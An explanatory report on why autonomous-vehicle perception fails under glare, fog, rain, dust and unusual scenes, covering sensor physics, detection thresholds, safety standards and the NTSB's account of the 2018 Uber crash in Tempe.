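# Autonomous vehicle perception failures under glare, weather and unusual scenes

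## How a driving system perceives the road, and what counts as a perception failure

Automated driving uses sensors and software to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. Perception is the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the road and the objects on it, such as a stationary truck 60 metres ahead in the same lane. What the vehicle does next depends on that description. Low sun, fog, rain and airborne dust can degrade the data before any software processes it. Software can also misinterpret good data, for instance when an object is unlike anything its developers provided for.

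Much of the public evidence on perception failures comes from two US federal agencies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, without assigning blame.

### One object through the pipeline

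The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives an unusually full public description of a working system. It covers a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test car killed a pedestrian. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had built the system. The design is now old, but *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives much the same sequence for a conventional system: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose the ATG car is travelling at 45 mph, the highest speed the company allowed, with a cyclist in the lane ahead.

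A driving system first senses its surroundings. The car had one lidar on its roof, a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, with a range of over 100 metres. Its eight radars, which time radio waves instead, reached 180 metres in a narrow 20-degree field and 65 metres in a wider one. Eleven cameras covered all directions around the car, and their useful range depended on the object's size and visibility. At this stage the computer has only laser points, radio echoes and pixels, and has not yet identified objects such as a cyclist.

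In detection, the software picks out some of those data as a separate object. Classification labels the object, and in ATG's system the label could be vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". The software chose the label by combining lidar, radar and camera data, ranking some sensors above others and favouring the latest observation. Tracking links detections over time so that the software can calculate the object's heading and speed.

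Path prediction then estimates where the object will go. ATG's software based this estimate on the object's track so far and the usual goal of objects in its class. For example, it could assign a bicycle in a travel lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", which it treated as static and ignored as a possible obstacle unless the object lay directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software also stopped using the earlier track, so a label that flickered between two classes repeatedly cost it the evidence of where the object was heading. ATG dropped this design after the crash.

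Planning compares the predicted paths with the car's own route and changes the car's speed or path where they meet. Braking then carries out the plan within set limits. ATG capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. A car at 45 mph covers 20 metres a second, and its stopping distance under those caps works out to about 42 metres. If the lidar first picks up a stationary object at 100 metres, the car has just under three seconds to complete all the steps before braking.

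Errors early in this chain carry through to later stages. Kapse gives the example of a misclassified traffic light, which leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. The chain also loses information, because a perception module typically passes on only a box around each object and a class label, so the planner never receives the rest of the scene. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers may tune perception for detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning.

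End-to-end systems are a response to that problem. In the narrowest form, a single learned network maps sensor data straight to steering and speed. The idea dates from 1989, when a small neural network called ALVINN steered a vehicle using a 30 by 32 unit camera image and a laser range finder. The term is now broader. Guan and colleagues explain that many current end-to-end systems still form internal maps, object lists or predictions, but training shapes all of these around the final driving plan. End-to-end training removes some of the brittle hand-offs, but it also makes errors harder to trace. An investigator could read in ATG's logs when the lidar detected an object and what label the software gave it, whereas a network that goes directly from pixels to steering may leave no such record.

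### Who must act when the sensors cannot show the road

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns a level to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at different levels on one trip. The level depends on the role the design gives the human, even if the human performs it badly. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. The scale excludes automatic emergency braking because it acts only briefly.

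The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system, here called a driver-assistance system, steers and controls speed while a human supervises at all times. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task, though only within set conditions at Levels 3 and 4.

Those conditions form the operational design domain (ODD), which is the range of roads, speeds, weather and light for which the makers designed the system. ATG's test domain around Tempe included mapped urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph, excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, and set no limit on lighting. The software would not engage away from a mapped route, but NTSB investigators found that the human operator was responsible for complying with the weather limits. Sensors or software may therefore not enforce every limit in an ODD.

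When glare or fog seriously impairs the sensors, who must respond depends on the level of automation. At Level 2, the driver must respond at once, whether or not the car gives a warning. At Level 3, SAE International (2016) expects the ADS to issue a request to intervene and keep driving for at least several seconds while a "fallback-ready" user takes over. At Levels 4 and 5, the ADS itself must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop out of traffic. Level 3 therefore needs software that detects the impairment several seconds before driving becomes impossible. If the software in a Level 4 car fails to detect it and nobody is at the wheel, no human can take over.

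US crash reporting follows the same division. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes that occur within 30 seconds of a Level 2 system or an ADS being in use and that involve a death, a hospital trip, an air bag deployment or a collision with a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. For an ADS, they must also report less serious crashes. The most serious reports are due within five days, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), and the agency uses them as an early warning of defects rather than as a representative sample.

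### Four failures that can end in the same crash

A car drives into an object that any passer-by could see. At least four different things may have gone wrong, illustrated here with invented cases:

- Lost signal: low sun washes out the camera image, and the stopped truck ahead leaves no usable trace in it.
- Misread object: the cameras record an overturned trailer sharply, and the software labels it as open road.
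- Unnoticed degradation: dust hides half the lane, and the system carries on at full speed without warning anyone.
- Wrong response: the software correctly places a pedestrian in the car's path, and the planner brakes too late.

Strictly, only the lost signal and the misread object are perception failures, since each gives the planner a wrong description of the road. Unnoticed degradation is a failure of degradation detection, the software meant to recognise that the sensors are impaired and to warn the driver or limit the system. A wrong response happens after perception has worked correctly. It is included here because a crash report may contain nothing to distinguish it from the other failures, even though it needs a different remedy. A second type of sensor, for example, may help against glare but will not help a planner that brakes late.

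Official categories only partly match these distinctions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla about its driver-assistance software, uses SAE's term "object and event detection and response", which covers both recognising a hazard and reacting to it, so a failure under that heading could be a misread object or a wrong response. The letter defines reduced visibility conditions as ones the vehicle cannot clear, such as light sources or airborne matter that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside this definition because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

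In that letter, NHTSA alleges that the software fails in reduced visibility to detect its own degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately. A lost signal gives rise to this unnoticed degradation. The two often occur together, but an investigator has to check for each separately, because a system that loses its view and promptly hands over control or slows down may never crash.

### The threshold trade-off

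Some misses result from the score threshold that developers must set. A detector typically gives each candidate object a score, say between 0 and 1, and the vehicle treats the object as real if it scores at least the threshold *t*. The miss rate is the probability that a real obstacle scores below *t*. The false-alarm rate is the probability that something harmless, such as a shadow or a patch of steam, scores *t* or more. With the same detector and data, lowering *t* never increases the miss rate and never reduces the false-alarm rate.

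Suppose a fleet meets 100 real obstacles and 10,000 harmless candidates in a month and brakes for everything that reaches the threshold. These numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Obstacles missed | False brakings | False share of all brakings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 20 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 600 | 86% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector mistakes only one in 200 harmless candidates for an obstacle, but a third of all brakings are still false because harmless candidates are so much more common than obstacles. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches four more obstacles but causes 550 more false brakings. That tradeoff makes sense only if one miss is at least as bad as about 138 false brakings. False brakings are also dangerous, because braking suddenly on a fast road can cause a rear-end crash.

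Bad weather worsens the tradeoff between missed obstacles and false alarms. If fog lowers the scores of real obstacles, a threshold of 0.5 that missed five of them on clear days might miss 30. Lowering the threshold would recover some of those, but it would also cause more false alarms than on a clear day, because mist and spray add harmless candidates.

A designer can also have the system wait for more data before acting, which delays its response. When avoiding a collision required harder braking than its limits allowed, ATG's system held off for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. A car at 45 mph travels 20 metres in that second. ATG told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms and the extreme manoeuvres they would cause.

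Regulators face the same problem with automatic emergency braking. A US rule will require it to work at speeds up to 90 mph, and NHTSA included tests for both collision avoidance and false activation. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed giving major carmakers two more years to comply, until September 2031. Model year 2025 vehicles had difficulty at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency also asked for comments and data on false braking.

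### Hazards with no broken part: ISO 21448

ISO 26262, the established safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers hazards caused by malfunctions and is based on the assumption that a system's intended function is safe. It therefore doesn't cover a camera that is dazzled by low sun but working as built. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote a companion standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without a component fault. That standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), applies to emergency braking and to automation from Level 1 to Level 5. Engineers usually shorten the subject to SOTIF.

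The standard attributes such hazards to a "functional insufficiency". This can lie in the specification, when it doesn't define what the system should do in some situation, or in performance, when a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the situation. An insufficiency can exist in a car for years without effect until a specific circumstance, called a triggering condition, causes it to produce dangerous behaviour. When low sun hides a truck from the camera, the sun is the triggering condition, the camera's limited ability to handle very bright and dark areas together is the performance insufficiency, and driving on towards the truck is the dangerous behaviour.

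A specification can fail in the same way even when the sensors are flawless. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes a pedestrian hidden from the car, perhaps behind a parked van. The triggering condition is the pedestrian's presence in the hidden area, and the insufficiency is that the car cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do. Part of the remedy is to include hidden areas in the car's model of the world and label them in the training data. ISO's draft of the standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gives the simpler example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification has gaps.

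ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 sometimes overlap. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns a light detector that has lost sensitivity to ISO 26262, and fog or dirt on a radar cover to ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside falls under both. ISO also counts foreseeable misuse among the possible triggering conditions, and gives an inattentive driver at Level 2 as an example of how people can contribute to the problem.

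*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a testing procedure that starts from the operational design domain (ODD), identifies triggering conditions within it, builds scenarios around them and judges the vehicle's response. This procedure suits glare and fog, which engineers can name in advance, better than unfamiliar objects, since nobody can list every load that might fall off a truck. ISO 21448 therefore covers known and unknown hazardous scenarios in separate chapters, and calls for an evaluation of the remaining risk from the unknown ones.

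The ISO standard covers a camera blinded by low sun but not deliberate attacks, such as a sticker designed to fool the camera. Both may produce the same wrong output, but attacks fall under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

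## Physics and laboratory measurements: what glare, fog, rain and dust do to sensors

Light and weather affect cameras, lidar and radar differently, largely because a camera records light from the scene, while lidar and radar depend on echoes of their own signals. Low sun mainly harms cameras. Fog and dust harm both cameras and lidar, but they harm lidar more because its light crosses the same air twice. Radar waves mostly pass through fog and dust, but heavy rain weakens them, and radar gives a much coarser picture even in clear weather.

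### Glare: full pixels and stray light

An image sensor is a grid of pixels that turn light into electric charge during a brief exposure. Each pixel can hold a limited amount of charge, and once it is full, it gives the same maximum reading however much more light arrives. Engineers call this saturation. If the image of a truck falls on saturated pixels, the data contain no outline of the truck for software to recover.

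The camera can shorten its exposure so that fewer pixels fill up, but the darkest areas then collect so little charge that electronic noise hides their detail. A sensor's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest levels it can record in one image. Engineers quote it in decibels (dB), and for cameras every 20 dB is a factor of ten. The sun's disc can be 100,000 times as bright as the shaded back of a truck below it, which is 100 dB. A 70 dB sensor covers only about 3,000 to 1, so it has to lose detail in either the brightest or the darkest areas.

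Most ways to widen a sensor's dynamic range have drawbacks. *A DMD-Based Adaptive Modulation Method for High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2026) compares several for a laboratory technique that measures how a surface deforms. Merging several exposures produces errors wherever something moves between them. Giving neighbouring pixels different sensitivities reduces resolution, and a sensor with a logarithmic response gives low contrast. The paper's own system uses an array of tiny mirrors to dim the bright areas before the light reaches the sensor. The paper lists no weakness for this system, but the test used a lamp and a sample under tension, not a moving car. Motion errors are the most awkward of these drawbacks for a car, because almost everything in the image moves.

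A wide dynamic range solves only part of the problem. *RB-Dust* (2023), a set of photographs of dusty fields, used a camera with a range of up to 140 dB, or ten million to one, which on paper is more than enough for a low sun. A wide range doesn't prevent veiling glare, in which some sunlight scatters inside the lens and spreads over the whole image before the sensor records anything. *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal* (2025) compared images of the same scenes with and without veiling glare, using two unconventional lenses, and found that it lowered contrast across the entire image and shifted colours.

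Suppose a pixel on the dark truck receives 100 photons and a pixel on the road beside it receives 200. If stray light adds 900 photons to each, the counts become 1,000 and 1,100, and the road goes from twice as bright as the truck to only 10% brighter. Software can subtract stray light that is spread evenly across the image, but not the random noise it adds. Photon counts vary by about their square root, so the noise on each pixel rises from between 10 and 14 photons to more than 30, while the difference between the pixels is still 100. Tesla says its software works directly from raw photon counts, but this does not remove the noise.

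Sunlight also contains the near-infrared wavelengths that lidars use, so a lidar facing the sun detects sunlight along with its own echoes. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) simulates this in software as background noise and spurious returns. Sunlight has almost no power at radar frequencies.

Outdoor measurements of glare are harder to find than the theory. For *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera*, Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) ran all three types of sensor side by side for two years and measured sunlight as well as weather, but the days they analyse are overcast, rainy or foggy. Their one mild case of glare came as fog cleared after sunrise, when the camera began to overexpose the white parts of its test chart and its measured sharpness became erratic.

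### Fog: how much signal is left

Fog droplets scatter light out of the straight path between an object and the sensor. They also scatter daylight into that path, which is why distant objects in fog turn pale. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a set of simulated driving scenes, add fog to camera images with the standard formula:

I = J exp(−βd) + A(1 − exp(−βd))

Here *I* is the brightness the camera records, *J* is the object's brightness in clear air, *d* is its distance and *A* is the brightness of the fog itself. The extinction coefficient β measures how strongly the fog removes light per metre. Subtracting *A* from both sides gives I − A = (J − A) exp(−βd), so the object's contrast against the fog falls as exp(−βd).

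β follows from the meteorological visibility *V*, the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. Since exp(−βV) = 0.05, β equals ln(20)/V, or about 3/V. The three fog levels in *FogDrive* have visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m, so their β values are 0.018, 0.03 and 0.06 per metre.

A lidar echo weakens with distance even in clear air, because the light spreads out. Fog also multiplies the echo by exp(−2αd), where α is the extinction coefficient at the laser's wavelength, d is the distance to the target, and the 2 accounts for the return trip. Visibility is based on visible light, but many car lidars use infrared light at about 905 nanometres (nm), so α can differ from β, the coefficient for visible light. The two are nearly equal in thick fog. Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, cite laboratory measurements in which the loss did not depend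 on wavelength between 600 and 1,500 nm when visibility was below 500 m.

In fog with a visibility of 100 m, a camera viewing a stationary car 50 m ahead keeps exp(−1.5), or about 22%, of the clear-air contrast. A lidar keeps exp(−3), or about 5%, of its clear-air echo, because its light crosses 100 m of fog on the way to the car and back.

A vehicle at 60 mph that brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the cap in the Uber test car's software, needs about 51 m to stop, not counting reaction time, so braking alone cannot prevent a crash with an obstacle 50 m away. If the system takes one second to react, the stopping distance rises to 78 m, and at that distance only about 10% of the contrast and 1% of the lidar echo remain. To stop within 50 m with the same delay, the vehicle would have to be travelling at about 45 mph or less.

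Whether a system detects the car depends on how reflective its surfaces are, as well as on these fractions. With only a twentieth of the echo, the system may still detect a reflective number plate but lose a dark coat in the noise.

### Droplets that produce false echoes

Droplets close to a lidar reflect some of its light back, and because they are so near, their echo can be stronger than that of a car behind them. The receiver records the returning light over time, but a typical lidar outputs only the two or three strongest peaks for each laser direction. If the car's echo is not among them, the sensor discards it before any perception software runs.

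Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured how often this happens. They recorded the full signal from an experimental lidar in an outdoor car park, with one to three vehicles 10 to 20 m away and machine-made fog in between. Recordings of the same scenes in clear air showed where each echo ought to be. They then sorted 7,527 foggy frames by how much of the vehicles' clear-air echo strength was left:

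- With at least 70% left, the vehicle's echo was among the three strongest peaks in 87.1% of the laser directions that crossed it.
- With 40% to 70% left, the share was 65.8%.
- With less than 40% left, it was 34.9%, and a lidar that kept only the strongest peak would have retained just 11.6%.

The threshold for the worst group is not extreme. By the formula above, even fog with 100 m visibility would leave only about 40% of the echo from a car 15 m away. But the percentages may not apply to a fast road, because the fog in the car park was patchy and Ikeda and colleagues have not yet tested natural fog or distant vehicles.

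Bijelic and colleagues tested four lidars, now dated, in a fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France. A person carried half-metre-square panels along the chamber, and the researchers noted the last point at which each lidar detected them. When visibility was below 40 m, the lidars' maximum detection range was less than 25 m, even for a panel that reflected 90% of the light. Moisture on the panels may have strengthened their echoes, so the researchers treat the measured ranges as upper limits.

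Adjusting the sensors helped a little. Keeping the last echo instead of the strongest recovered more of the scene, since the last one is more likely to come from a solid object. Together with better noise settings, this added a few metres of range. Raising the laser power on one lidar also increased its range, but its automatic setting averaged only level 5 out of 7. Bijelic and colleagues suspect that strong echoes from the nearby fog caused the control software to limit the power.

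Two fogs with the same visibility can affect a lidar differently if their droplets differ in size. The chamber could produce fog with small or large droplets, and at a visibility of about 13 m, the lidars did worse with small ones. In thinner fog, the difference disappeared or reversed.

The false echoes can be used to estimate how dense the fog is, because close to the sensor their strength falls with distance at a rate that depends on β. *Reading the Fog* does this with echoes from between 0.5 and 3 m away, which other software would discard as noise.

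### Radar: long waves and little detail

Car radars commonly work at about 77 gigahertz (GHz), a wavelength of roughly 4 mm. Fog droplets are 1 to 40 micrometres across, at least 100 times smaller, so they scatter very little of the wave. Panwar and colleagues consider the effect so slight that they add no fog to their simulated radar data.

Radar's long wavelength also causes its main weakness, poor angular resolution. The narrowest beam an antenna can form, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. An antenna 10 cm wide therefore gives a beam of about 0.04 radians, or 2.3 degrees. At 100 m that beam is 4 m across, wider than a traffic lane, so a stopped car and the guard rail beside it can merge into one echo. The lidar in *Fog-FWL* measured in horizontal steps of 0.1 degrees, which is 17 cm at the same distance.

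*Near-Range Environmental Perception for Inland Waterway Vessels* (2024) compared car radars with lidar on a waterway. The radars returned 30 to 50 times fewer points, although the gap was much smaller in natural surroundings than in the city. Radio waves can also bounce off several surfaces before they return, and the longer path makes an echo appear where there is no object.

Radar has particular difficulty with stationary objects. It measures relative speed directly, from the change in the echo's frequency, which distinguishes a moving car from its surroundings. But a stopped truck approaches the radar at almost the same speed as the bridge above it and the metal drain cover in front of it. With a coarse beam, the data may not show which of them is blocking the lane. This worsens the trade-off between missed obstacles and false braking.

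### Rain: wet air and wet glass

Raindrops can be several millimetres across, similar to the wavelength of a car radar, so rain weakens the radar signal far more than fog does. Smith and colleagues measured this effect outdoors from January 2022 to March 2024, using sensors that faced fixed targets up to 250 m away at a weather research site in Cardington, England.

On 20 October 2022 the rain there peaked at 112 mm per hour, about as heavy as UK rain normally gets. The radar echo from a target 175 m away fell by 20 dB, leaving only 1% of its power, and the target almost vanished. Some hail also fell, which may have added to the loss. A straight line fitted to the day's data gives a loss of 0.157 dB for each extra millimetre of rain per hour. At 10 mm per hour, that would remove about 30% of the echo.

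That result seems to conflict with an older test. *Performance of laser and radar ranging devices in adverse environmental conditions* (Ryde and Hillier, 2009) found radar "relatively unaffected" by artificial rain of 50 to 70 mm per hour, whereas the line from Cardington implies a loss of 8 to 11 dB at those rates. Both can be right, because the loss grows with distance and a strong target can lose 90% of its echo and still be detected.

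Rain also produces its own echoes. For *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024), Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues placed an adult-sized dummy at eight distances from 3 to 44 m in an indoor test hall. In artificial rain of 98 mm per hour, the radar recorded more points than expected out to 15 m, even though the radar stored only detections that recurred. Their starting formulas predict that rain weakens radar slightly more than lidar, in relative terms, and that fog weakens lidar far more than radar.

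Lidar behaved less predictably at Cardington. In the downpour, the echoes from its target weakened but the number of points on the target rose, possibly because the wet surface scattered more light. Software that used the point count to measure lidar performance would have given the wrong result. In light rain later that morning, echo strength had no clear relation to the rain rate. More generally, *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* reports that lidar's chance of detecting distant objects falls below 50% in heavy rain.

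Smith and colleagues measured the camera's sharpness by how fine a pattern could be before it lost half its contrast. Sharpness fell as the rain intensified, but the heaviest rain came before sunrise, and darkness caused much of the loss. Later rain, at less than 7 mm per hour, sometimes reduced sharpness even further because of drops on the window in front of the lens. These drops began to affect the image about half an hour after the rain started and degraded it as much as heavy rain in the air did.

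Water on surfaces may also weaken radar echoes in fog. During a foggy night and morning in March 2022, visibility at Cardington stayed low and fairly steady from about 3 a.m., but the radar echoes kept getting weaker. Smith and colleagues attribute this to water collecting on the targets and the sensor. *FogDrive*'s assumption that fog does not affect radar may therefore hold for fog in the air but not when the radar's cover is wet. All three types of sensor also took time to recover after the heavy rain had stopped.

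This makes it hard to write a weather limit into an operational design domain. A rule such as "no driving above 50 mm of rain per hour" assumes that someone can measure the rain where the car is and that the sensors respond to it consistently. At Cardington, five instruments counted and sized raindrops on a 250 m site, but the uncertainty in the one-minute rain rate still reached about 20 mm per hour.

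Test chambers avoid that problem because researchers can set the weather and repeat it. However, artificial drops often differ from natural ones in size and spacing, and chamber walls can reflect radar. In one chamber, the lidars recorded the streams from the sprinklers as vertical pillars. The Cardington site had natural weather but no moving vehicles, so there was no road spray or mud.

### Dust

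Researchers have studied dust less than fog or rain. *Design of Dust-Filtering Algorithms for LiDAR Sensors Using Intensity and Range Information* lists six well-known public driving datasets, including Waymo's, and reports that none contains dust. Much of the evidence on dust comes from mining, farming and construction.

Ryde and Hillier give the clearest limit for lidar. In tests in a controlled area filled with dust, they found that laser scanners suit targets closer than 25 m if each metre of air lets through more than 92% to 93% of the light. If that figure is for one-way travel, the exponential fog formula converts it to a visibility of roughly 36 to 41 m. This is close to the result from the fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, where lidars stopped detecting bright panels within 25 m once visibility dropped below 40 m. The agreement suggests that the formula is a fair first guess for dust,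 although dust particles vary more in shape and material than water droplets.

Hadj-Bachir, de Souza and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles*, released clouds of flour, cement and calcium carbonate in a garage, with a car 16 m and a truck 40 m from two lidars. Both vehicles remained detectable through a thin cloud 6 m from the sensors, but a dense cloud at the same distance hid them completely. The dust's own echo was stronger when the cloud was nearer, so dust from the vehicle just ahead may be worse than the same amount farther away. The researchers describe the clouds only as low or high in density, so readers cannot check the result against a formula.

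A filter can remove some of the false points. In a test with a dust cloud raised by a vehicle, *Autoware in Construction* (2026) found that dust gave weak echoes, while traffic cones and a mannequin behind it gave stronger ones. Its filter therefore flags points with echoes below a set strength. But the ground behind the dust gave weak echoes too, so the filter might also remove a dark object there. Dust can also give strong echoes, and in the garage tests the echo from the dense cloud was intense enough to dazzle the lidar.

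Dust affects radar much less than lidar. Dust particles in surface mines are several hundred times smaller than a radar's wavelength, according to *Vehicle Autonomy to Ecosystem Intelligence*, a review of mining research. The review describes field trials on haul trucks carrying both lidar and 77 GHz radar, in which the radar's range and number of measurements held steady. Ryde and Hillier likewise found little effect on radar when dust cut visibility to 10 m. But they judged their radar inadequate for locating haul trucks, because it scanned too slowly, picked up too much clutter and was accurate only to 0.3 m on a truck.

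Dust in the air lowers contrast in camera images much as fog does, and dust on the lens stays there after the cloud has gone. *RB-Dust* describes a compressed-air hose fitted to clean the lens between recordings. Its paired images show fields with and without dust, which helps developers of software that removes dust from images, but they do not show how much contrast is lost at a known dust density.

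The table sets the sensors against the four conditions.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Disagreements and gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glare | Saturated pixels and stray light hide objects | Sunlight adds noise and false points | Almost no effect expected | Missing: outdoor tests of car sensors facing a low sun, with measured light levels |
| Fog | Contrast falls as exp(−βd) | Echo falls by a further exp(−2αd), and droplets add false echoes | Little loss in the air, more from wet surfaces | Panwar and colleagues assume no radar loss, but Smith and colleagues measured some. Missing: full lidar signals in natural fog at long range |
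| Rain | Drops on the glass can do as much harm as a downpour | Echo weakens in heavy rain, but the number of points can rise | Echo fell by 20 dB at 175 m in rain above 100 mm per hour | Ryde and Hillier found little effect on radar at 50 to 70 mm per hour. Missing: road spray at Cardington, and a downpour there in full daylight |
| Dust | Lower contrast, and dirt on the lens | A dense cloud hid a car 16 m away | Little effect at 10 m visibility, but coarse data | Dust echoes were intense for Hadj-Bachir and colleagues and weak in *Autoware in Construction*. Missing: camera contrast at measured dust densities |

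## A crash investigation in full: the 2018 Uber collision in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber ATG's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and there was no precipitation. According to the NTSB, the driving system reported no sensor failure during the trip, and its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Weather and glare therefore played no part. The software misinterpreted what its sensors had detected, and when it eventually identified the danger, it withheld braking.

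### What the sensors received

Herzberg was about 107 m away when the radar detected her. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later at roughly 100 m, close to the limit of its range. ATG had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier, and five of the six street lamps near the site were working.

The cameras did less well. Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact in recordings from both the system's forward camera and a separate dash camera. She wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no side reflectors. But the dash-camera video makes the road look darker than it was, and NTSB investigators who visited at the same hour found much better visibility. Four days after the crash, police placed an officer in dark clothes at the edge of the road with a bicycle, and a colleague driving the crash car could see her from 194 m. That probably overstates how far away a driver could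 have seen Herzberg, since the colleague was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

Darkness weakened the cameras but not the lidar or radar, which send out their own signals. The system kept tracking Herzberg until the car hit her. The NTSB did not determine whether a clearer camera image would have led the software to classify her correctly.

### Five seconds of changing labels

ATG gave investigators a playback of the sensor data, from which the NTSB compiled this timeline. Speeds are in mph.

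| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path | Car's response to her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static, outside the car's path | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static, outside the car's path | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car | None |
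| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static, outside the car's path | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane, next to the car | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
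| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The car slowed slightly after 2.5 seconds because its route turned right at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned a path to the right of her, assuming she was standing still. She was walking from the car's left to its right, into that path, and the plan failed 0.3 seconds later.

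### Why the software never predicted that she would cross

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical study used in the final report, explains that each time ATG's software gave Herzberg a new label, it stopped using her tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already located her.

Without that history, the software could not determine that she was crossing. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 cm in a tenth of a second, which is easy to lose in measurement error, but 4.2 m in three seconds, about the width of a lane on N. Mill Avenue. The system tracked Herzberg long enough to measure a crossing of that size, but it kept restarting the measurement. It even lost the radar's initial speed estimate, because it treated the lidar detection 0.4 seconds later as a new object.

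The software's prediction of her path depended almost entirely on how it labelled her. When the label was "vehicle" or "bicycle" and lasted for more than an instant, the software assigned her the goal of following the lane and predicted that she would travel alongside the car. When the label was "other", it treated her as static, because it had no usual behaviour to apply to an unknown object. Treating someone who is walking towards the car's path as static delays any response until she has reached it.

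Labeling Herzberg a pedestrian would have solved only part of the problem. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because ATG had not designed it to account for jaywalking. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed movement, but only if the label "pedestrian" persisted, and it never gave Herzberg that label. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, written before the final report, described a system that could not label anyone a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. According to the final report, the system could identify pedestrians elsewhere but did not assign them crossing as a goal.

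The reason the software never labelled her correctly is less clear. The NTSB links the failure to the lack of a crosswalk in one passage and to the general difficulty of identifying objects in another. A certificate, a mathematical proof that small changes to an input cannot alter the output, would not have helped, because the software mislabelled the original input.

The software was not designed to account for jaywalking, which was common on the road. ATG's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included motorised dummies that crossed in front of the car. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. In June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians in one day on a stretch of about 150 m that had no sidewalk, although a nearby concert probably raised the number. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, with signs telling people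 not to cross there.

### One second without braking

ATG limited the car's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) and its jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). A situation counted as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require exceeding either limit. At the jerk limit, the car took 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to the full 7 m/s².

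An emergency triggered the one-second pause in braking that ATG called action suppression. The system gave the operator no alert when the pause began. If the hazard remained afterwards, there were two possibilities:

- If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the system braked as hard as the limits allowed.
- If it could not, the system sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It did not brake hard merely to make the impact less severe.

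These rules make sense for a false alarm or a hazard that moves away by itself, but they almost guarantee a collision with a real obstacle that stays in the path. Suppression starts only when the car can no longer stop within its limits, and it lasts a second, during which the car in Tempe travelled about 19 m.

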